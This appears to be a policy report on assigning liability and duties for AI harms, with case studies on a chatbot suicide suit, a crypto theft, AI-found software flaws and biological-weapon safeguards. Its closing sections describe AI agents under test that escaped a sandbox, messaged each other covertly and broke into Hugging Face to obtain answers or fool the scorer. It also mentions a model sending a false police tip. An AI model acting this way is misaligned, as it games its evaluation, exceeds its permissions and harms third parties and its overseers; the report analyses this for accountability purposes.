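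A similar treaty for AI would make the United States pay foreign victims whenever an American model caused a disaster. The government would then have a strong reason to license developers and make them buy insurance, as it already does with private rocket companies. A rocket's launch site is easy to identify, but a model might be trained in Texas, modified in Brazil and run on servers in Ireland, so the treaty would have to say which country was the "launching" one. The countries with the most AI companies would have the most to lose by signing. Tran also questions whether public money should cover private technological risks when the public benefit is unclear.

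### How current law divides the work

Individual US states have set the country's first binding rules for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists laws passed by California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
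| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
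| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable against these developers since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from models whose training computation cost over $100 million | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

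SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the plan, publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The RAISE Act is similar and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

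These laws leave the developer to choose most of its own precautions. AEI thinks this is the right way to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws make it harder to hide a danger, but they do little to bind rivals. A developer can publish a modest plan and keep to it. If it breaks a stricter plan, a $1 million fine is far less than the $130 million it might gain by launching early. US states also have no foreign intelligence agencies, and the Constitution forbids them from making treaties.

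The European Union goes further by requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to document how the model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The AI Act classifies the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", a label that applies by default if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

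The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to fix the model or take it off the European market. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $600 million, enough to outweigh the gain from launching early even if the developer had only a 50% chance of being caught.

It is too soon to know how firmly the office will use these powers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the first few months. About three weeks after the powers took effect, the Commission asked several companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they were complying. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said the Act is adequate for dealing with autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised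 the Act's enforcement and thinks companies aren't doing enough to keep control of their models.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by the autumn of 2026. The most ambitious proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar US states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year. US states would largely keep their power over deployment, according to American Action Forum's *The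 Hugging Face Incident*.

Having Washington regulate AI development and the states regulate deployment makes some sense, because an AI model is the same in every state while its uses vary. But the two sets of rules can affect each other. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model, built by researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, of a developer and a company that adapts its AI. A weak safety rule that applied only to the second company could make the final product less safe. For example, that company might add $2 million of safety work, and the developer might respond by cutting $3 million of its own. In the model, well-chosen rules for both companies avoided this and sometimes left both better off. Congress would therefore take a risk by blocking state laws on developers and dropping the federal audits meant to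 replace them.

In July, Obernolte and others moved part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act's requirements, including independent audits, would depend on a developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

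*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks on a stronger measure, under which the government could block the release of an unsafe model and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no bill text by mid-September.

### Ordering a model to stop

The government has already restricted access to AI models without a law designed for the purpose. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Fast Company Middle East reports that Anthropic temporarily withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

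Officials may have had good reasons, including secret ones. But an order about foreigners also cut off American users, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities.

Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran want to replace such improvised orders with a clear procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users or shut a model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps if it was proportionate. The company could ask a federal court to review the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Inspectors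 would check that it had complied.

This is a sensible division of work, because only the developer can build the switch and the government can force the developer to use it. But the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. The June order was about what Anthropic's models could do, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's models were being tested in July 2026 when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company's lawyers could argue that the bill wouldn't apply. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both episodes. The switch also wouldn't shut down copies of a published model.

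Foreign governments worry instead about Washington's control over models that people use around the world. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports growing unease abroad about this control. A German hospital that depends on an American model could lose it because of a decision in which Germany had no say. Agreeing in advance on warnings and backup systems would reduce that danger.

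### The case against relying on the state

Governments may do a task badly even when only they can do it. Officials often know less about AI than the companies do. Homeland Security would use its emergency powers through CISA, which has already lost most of its chemical security staff. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a skilled inspector might approve a dangerous model.

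Companies can also turn regulation to their advantage. Stout argues that a ban on open models would mainly protect a few American developers from competition. He also thinks export controls often backfire. A study he cites found that American controls on exports to China in 2007 reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents in the same technologies.

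The hardest problem is that governments want powerful AI for themselves. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon argued that the law should set such limits, not a supplier. That is a fair point about who has the right to decide, but a department that wants fewer restrictions is a poor choice to judge whether a model is safe. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

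### Private verifiers and other replies

The lack of expertise is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private companies to do much of the checking. The government would set the required result, such as a very low chance that a model could escape from a test environment. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to confirm that it met this requirement. Verifiers could pay higher salaries than an agency can, and they would compete to find better tests.

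Verifiers might also compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the banks selling mortgage investments and gave top grades to many bad ones. A verifier that earned $5 million a year from a developer would lose that money by being the strictest in the market. The government could instead assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also plant known flaws to see whether the verifiers noticed them, much as NIST will run mock attacks on DNA suppliers. The government would need some expertise to do this, but less than it would need to test every model itself.

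The state is still needed when private verifiers check AI models. Verifiers can find that a model is unsafe, but someone with legal authority has to block its release. Verifiers also have no right to accept a grave risk on everyone else's behalf.

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, but it helps if regulators publish their reasons, courts can review their decisions, and there is more than one regulator. A developer that wins over officials in Washington still has to deal with California and the European Union. That is an argument against blocking state AI laws, even though a single national standard would be cheaper to follow.

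Nuclear power offers a partial answer to the conflict between buying AI and regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator should likewise be independent of the defence department. Independence wouldn't stop a president who believed the country was in a race from overruling the regulator, and only an agreement with the rival state would remove the reason to race.

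When a government fails at work that needs its powers, companies can't take over, because a developer has no right to raid a data centre or sign a treaty. But a developer can still decide what to build and when to release it. If it knows that its government can't yet protect a very dangerous model from foreign spies, reasonable care may mean not training that model until the government can.

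## The whole procedure applied to four AI harms

The four tests work best on one specific harm at a time. "Who is responsible for AI fraud?" has no single answer, but "who should stop a bank's payment agent from obeying forged invoices?" does. For each harm, take the tests in this order:

1. Ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply, counting the burden on users. That party gets the duty of prevention. If several parties each have a precaution that costs less than the harm it would avert, each must take its own. If nobody can tell who could do it most cheaply, choose the party that can most easily get the others to act, often the developer.
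2. Ask what share of the harm that party should expect to pay for, allowing for bankruptcy and the chance that nobody sues. If it is nearly all, rely mainly on liability. If it is a substantial part, add minimum rules. If it is almost none, rely on rules and have an outsider verify that the party follows them.
3. Ask whether the party and its insurers could pay for the worst plausible loss. If they could, they pay. If only a government could, it should offer a backstop and charge for it according to risk. If even a government couldn't, put the effort into prevention, which may mean forbidding the activity.
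4. Ask whether any task needs secret intelligence, lawful force, a rule that binds rivals, agreement with other states, or the acceptance of a grave risk on the public's behalf. A government must take on those tasks and leave the rest where the first three tests put them.

The duty to respond goes to whoever could limit the damage fastest once it starts, apart from any work that needs a government's powers.

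This report assembled the procedure from parts found in economics and law, but no court or regulator has adopted the whole. The order of the tests matters because nearly every serious harm involves some police work, so anyone who began with the fourth test would be tempted to give governments a lot of work that companies can do more cheaply.

### A chatbot accused of encouraging a suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted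 anyone.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards. Neither account is a court's finding. Similar suits have followed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

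OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and it could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost because only it could have seen the danger in the messages as he wrote them. How much it should have done depends on the burden of taking precautions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning. If staff spent ten minutes a week on each of 1.2 million users, the company would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the reviewers would be worth their cost if they prevented about 40 deaths a year. This estimate leaves out the loss of privacy, which might stop some people from talking about their feelings at all. Training the model never to discuss methods would cost far less and should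 come first.

Liability ought to work fairly well. The company can afford the damages, the chat records are evidence, and bereaved families have a strong reason to sue. The *Garcia* ruling that a chatbot is a product may also help them. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, in which case families would have to prove carelessness. An obvious malfunction can be evidence of carelessness. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Months of conversation contain few moments that clear, though an offer to write a suicide note would come close.

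Insurance matters less in this case. A hundred awards of $10 million each would total $1 billion, more than three times the coverage OpenAI reportedly held in 2025, but a company that large could pay it.

A government does need to set a minimum standard for all chatbots, because a company whose chatbot breaks off a conversation may lose the user to a rival whose chatbot carries on. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue.

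OpenAI should therefore prevent this harm, and pay when it has been careless. Independent testers should verify the safeguards using long simulated conversations, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. The company should respond first, by directing the user to a crisis line and, if the user is a child, contacting a parent. Emergency services have to handle the rest of the response.

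The duty to pay is the hardest to decide. If the records show that Adam Raine got around reasonable safeguards by deceiving the chatbot, a jury could decide that OpenAI had taken enough care. The deception matters much less if OpenAI's software had already flagged hundreds of his messages, because the monitoring had worked despite it. If another company had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model and turned off the warnings, most of the responsibility would move to that deployer.

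### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had begun in June, when an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets downloaded a programming tool they had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but by then the hackers knew who his colleagues were. They next approached another engineer who was looking for work (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed head of a company that didn't exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

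On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a script that emptied the wallets. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers, and Binance had to work out a new procedure for revoking the hackers' access while the theft was under way. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion.

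According to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026), the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies involvement.

Binance could have prevented this theft most cheaply because it decided what the AI tool could reach, who could approve a transfer and how much money to keep in wallets connected to the internet. Suppose that requiring a second approval, from a separate computer, for every large transfer would have cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 3% to 1%. That would have saved $126 million a year on average.

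A foreign state's involvement doesn't excuse the company, because much of the attack was familiar. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX said experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the AI tool was the only new element. An investigation of the AI alone would therefore miss most of the precautions that could have helped.

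Payment went unusually well. Binance promised the next day, in its *Security Incident Update*, to cover all losses. It then listed the sources of the money as its emergency fund, part of a separate insurance fund for futures trading, and its treasury (Binance, 2026). Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that Binance had repaid its users by early December and had about $500 million left in the emergency fund. Even a full fund of about $1 billion would have covered less than a sixth of the theft.

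Binance had good reason to protect its customers' money, since it paid for the loss. It had less reason to protect anyone else. United Nations investigators have reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund weapons programmes, and the people those weapons threaten can't sue an exchange. That harm justifies minimum security rules for exchanges, with a regulator to check compliance, even when every customer is repaid.

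Smaller exchanges would also fail the third test. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that the US government insures personal bank deposits up to $250,000 but offers cryptocurrency owners nothing similar. An exchange with $1 billion of its own could have repaid only 16 cents of each dollar owed. Regulators could require exchanges to hold reserves or insurance in proportion to the money they keep for customers.

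Binance had to respond first because only it could shut off the hackers' access. After that, the response needed both companies and the state, because companies can freeze money but only governments can impose sanctions or arrest the thieves. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how American agencies published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged exchanges to block them.

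The AI developer's share depends on what the tool did. If it ran on an outside developer's model and did only what Binance let its engineers do, the fault lay in the permissions Binance had set. If the model broke a limit the developer had promised it would respect, the developer should pay part of the bill.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people can fix

In April 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, Anthropic said one of its newest models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

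Repairs have lagged far behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software, or about one repair for every 23 flaws.

The danger became obvious in October, when researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK found that attackers had broken into a researcher's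 decoy servers by 26 October, but knew of no mass attacks.

Three parties can each take a worthwhile precaution against such attacks. Before reporting a flaw, the AI developer can confirm that it is real and draft a repair. The maintainers can check and release the repair, and website owners can install it.

Liability gives maintainers little reason to hurry. Free software usually comes with a licence that disclaims responsibility, and many maintainers are volunteers with no money to pay damages. Insurers would also struggle, because one flaw in PHP could affect thousands of their clients on the same day.

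The main problem is who should fund the repairs. Suppose each of the 4,866 flaws takes $5,000 of expert time to fix. Fixing them all would cost about $24 million. Clubic reported in November 2026 that, by VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If they exploited the same share of these flaws and each exploit did $2 million of damage, the total harm would be about $136 million. The repairs would be worth making, but maintainers who paid for them would see almost none of the benefit.

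| Who might pay | Reason to charge them | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The AI developer that found the flaw | Its reports create the urgent work, and it has the money | It didn't write the flaw, and a charge for each discovery would discourage it from looking |
| Companies that sell products containing the software | They profit from it and can pass the cost to customers | Each would rather leave the bill to the others |
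| Governments | Everyone gains from secure software, including public services | Taxpayers would subsidise profitable companies |
| Maintainers | They know the code best | Many are unpaid and could simply quit |

Companies that sell products built on free software should provide most of the money, but they haven't reliably done so voluntarily. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, much of the internet depended on this encryption software, yet it was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. A government could solve this with a levy on software sales. At 0.01% of $500 billion in sales, it would raise $50 million, twice the repair bill in the example. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will instead require companies to deal with flaws in the free components of their products and to share any repair they write with the maintainer.

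AI developers should pay to make their reports of software flaws easy to use. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it pledged up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can help people find flaws and draft repairs, but they don't cover the wages of the people who must check that a repair is safe for millions of computers. Governments should fund repairs to software that public services rely on and no company sells.

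Once the money is in place, it is reasonable to make maintainers responsible for releasing fixes. Outsiders such as VulnCheck can verify progress if they count fixes as well as reports. In an emergency, website owners have to protect their own sites while government agencies spread the warning. A business that ignored an available fix for months should pay for the harm to its customers.

This assignment treats the AI developer mainly as a helpful inspector. That would be unfair if the developer sold the same ability to attackers before maintainers could catch up, because it would be profiting from the danger. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. If attackers can easily bypass those safeguards, Anthropic's share of the repair bill should rise.

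### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Developers have warned about this harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such a weapon. A month later, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models could give novices meaningful help in making one.

Some earlier evidence was more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

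Developers use several layers of protection. They can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks the most dangerous ones. They can also close suspicious accounts and give vetted scientists a less restricted version of the model.

Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the separate filter stops 95% of the rest, so 0.5% get through. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the chance of getting one rises with more attempts, so developers need to notice and ban people who keep trying.

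The filter also wastes honest users' time. If people ask a million biology questions a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, that is about 5,000 questions a day. At $20 of wasted time each, those errors cost users about $37 million a year. If the filter cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by just 0.01 percentage points, it would save $100 million a year on average, so the developer ought to use it.

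The developer should therefore have the duty to prevent its model from helping, but the threat of damages won't be enough to enforce it, because a pandemic could cost far more than any developer and its insurers could pay. So rules have to set the minimum safeguards, and someone independent has to verify them before the model is released.

Governments have to hold every developer to the same standard. They may also have to run the most sensitive tests themselves, because a good test could require secret knowledge about weapons that no company should have. Intelligence agencies have to look for people trying to build such weapons, and governments have to make sure that DNA suppliers screen their orders. These last two measures still work when an attacker gets around the model's safeguards.

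After an attack, public health agencies would lead the response, and the developer would cut off the dangerous ability and give investigators its records. The developer and its insurers should pay as much as they can, but taxpayers and victims would bear most of the cost. Charging the developer a risk-based fee before release would at least give it a reason to reduce the danger.

The assignment depends heavily on how much the model adds. If new trials found that novices did no better with the model than with a search engine, special safeguards would burden scientists for little benefit. The assignment also changes if the developer wants to publish the weights, since users could then remove the safeguards. A government should decide whether to allow publication for a model with this ability. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another achieves little,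 and the government should spend more on vaccines and on controlling dangerous materials.

### Common failures and their signs

Two parties may share a duty that neither carries out. For example, a developer might tell deployers in its terms to test the model for their own purposes, while a deployer relies on the developer's tests in its risk assessment. The sign is that each party names the other in its documents. A quick check is to ask each separately who would switch the system off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If their answers differ, one party should be clearly responsible for the task, and the other should have to report any problem it sees.

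A duty can also go to a party that lacks the means to perform it. The usual sign is a growing backlog, like the thousands of reported flaws waiting for repair. Another sign is that the party completes the paperwork but never finds anything wrong. Before assigning a duty, it helps to ask what budget, access and legal authority the party has. A volunteer maintainer may have access but no budget, and a safety agency may have legal authority but too few experts. Someone must then supply what is missing, or the duty should go to another party.

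People can mistake payment for prevention, partly because a victim who has been compensated is less likely to complain. Binance repaid its customers, but more than half of the stolen money was still beyond its reach in early November. One sign of this mistake is a fee or insurance premium that stays the same however careful the company becomes. Another is an accident report that describes the compensation in detail but barely mentions changes to security. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. An outsider should still check whether those changes would stop a similar attack, because an exchange that needs its customers back has a strong reason to say the problem is solved.

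## Who was responsible for the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI ran the test and was best placed to contain the agents, but American computer-crime law mainly covers people who intend to break in.

### From the test environment to Hugging Face

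OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model it never meant to release. The company had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to send each other messages through software that the sandbox relied on, and eventually exploited flaws in that software to reach the internet. They targeted Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material about the test.

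| Date in 2026 | Event, mostly from OpenAI's report |
|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in training uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
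| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

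OpenAI took nine days to recognise the agents as its own. On 19 July it received an alert about agents breaking into its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack.

Published figures differ mainly because they measure different things. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about four and a half days from the first recorded action on 9 July, but the agents spent only the last two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of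 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Dubach's total from later figures is 17,613.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), they also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect customer data, but it was referring to its own customers. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

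Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were trying to get a good score on the test OpenAI had set them.

### Other break-ins

The probing in May went further than OpenAI's report described. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found that agents took over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send the site strange files, apparently to look for weaknesses. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that this led to the July attack, but he argued that OpenAI could have prevented that attack if it had noticed the probing at the time.

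Agents also got into other services. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) lists cases at the software distributor RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and reports that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

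Some later discoveries were less serious or less certain. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes OpenAI's agents reading public information on the websites of two US government agencies. The research group Transluce also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, but couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. It later reported that one model, asked to perform example tasks on random webpages, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

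OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. An agent can escape its limits without entering anyone else's computer, so neither number is a count of break-ins.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, generally applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or intentionally damages one. A person who sends an agent to steal from a bank's servers clearly meets that condition. OpenAI, by contrast, asked its agents to solve test problems and tried, inadequately, to keep them off the internet.

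Prosecutors can't easily use the agents' own intentions either. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Such reasoning would incriminate a human employee, but American law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a crime, so a court has no offender whose intent it could attribute to the company.

A developer could still meet the intent requirement if it learned that its agents were inside another company's systems and let them carry on. There is no public evidence that OpenAI knew about the July break-in before 20 July, when it began shutting the tests down.

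Victims can sue for losses under the same act, but they also have to show intentional access, and the act expressly bars claims for negligent software design. Ordinary negligence law is therefore the more likely route. Products liability wouldn't help much, because these agents escaped from an internal test.

Hugging Face would have the best negligence claim, since it had to investigate the attack, rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI might reply that these are purely financial losses, which negligence law rarely covers. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had interfered with its computers, which are its property, but courts disagree on when tampering with data counts as property damage.

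Hugging Face may not want to sue. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record reported that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Hugging Face has since agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of its chips and has little reason to take a large customer to court.

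### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, so the argument over whether these agents went "rogue" matters in court.

The California Attorney General's Office, led by Rob Bonta, argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that "science fiction fantasies" obscure decisions that people made. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If that is right, the agents' behaviour does not excuse OpenAI.

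OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It involved previously unknown software flaws, and hundreds of agents cooperated even though the company had meant to isolate them from each other. Outsiders were surprised too. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones. If nobody could reasonably have expected it, OpenAI may have taken reasonable care and still failed to prevent the attack.

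OpenAI can be at fault even if the behaviour was new, because the test in American negligence law is usually whether a company should have expected harm of the same general kind, not the exact sequence of events. If OpenAI should have expected agents to escape and damage someone else's systems, it didn't need to predict that they would organise themselves through an improvised message board.

There were public warnings about that kind of harm. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) describes an earlier case at Anthropic, in which a researcher asked an early version of the company's Mythos model to try to escape a sandbox and send a message. The model did so and then, without being asked, took further steps to gain broad internet access.

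OpenAI's own warnings were more specific, and each one strengthens the case against it. In early May, the company might reasonably have missed an agent leaving notes for others, because the behavior was new. But by 5 July it knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted the tests two days later.

The two sides disagree about P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula. Suppose a two-week halt to look for remaining flaws would have cost $10 million and prevented a break-in that would cost outsiders $50 million. If the chance of that break-in was 30%, the halt would have saved outsiders $15 million on average, so restarting without it was careless. The average saving falls to $5 million if the chance was only 10%, which would make restarting reasonable.

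OpenAI can fairly reply that warnings look clearer in hindsight. Its staff had fixed the flaw they found and reported it to the software's maker, and the agents then used a different flaw. OpenAI also says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. That defence is weaker, because courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs.

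The company also helped to create the behaviour. During training, it sometimes rewarded models that got results by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and its later review found that this probing became more common during one training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's investigation found the training may have rewarded this inadvertently. So although "rogue" fairly describes agents acting against instructions, it is misleading about the cause.

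On balance, OpenAI looks careless for restarting the tests so soon. Running them at all was less clearly careless, since someone has to find out how well a model can hack before it is released.

### Who has sued, and who is investigating

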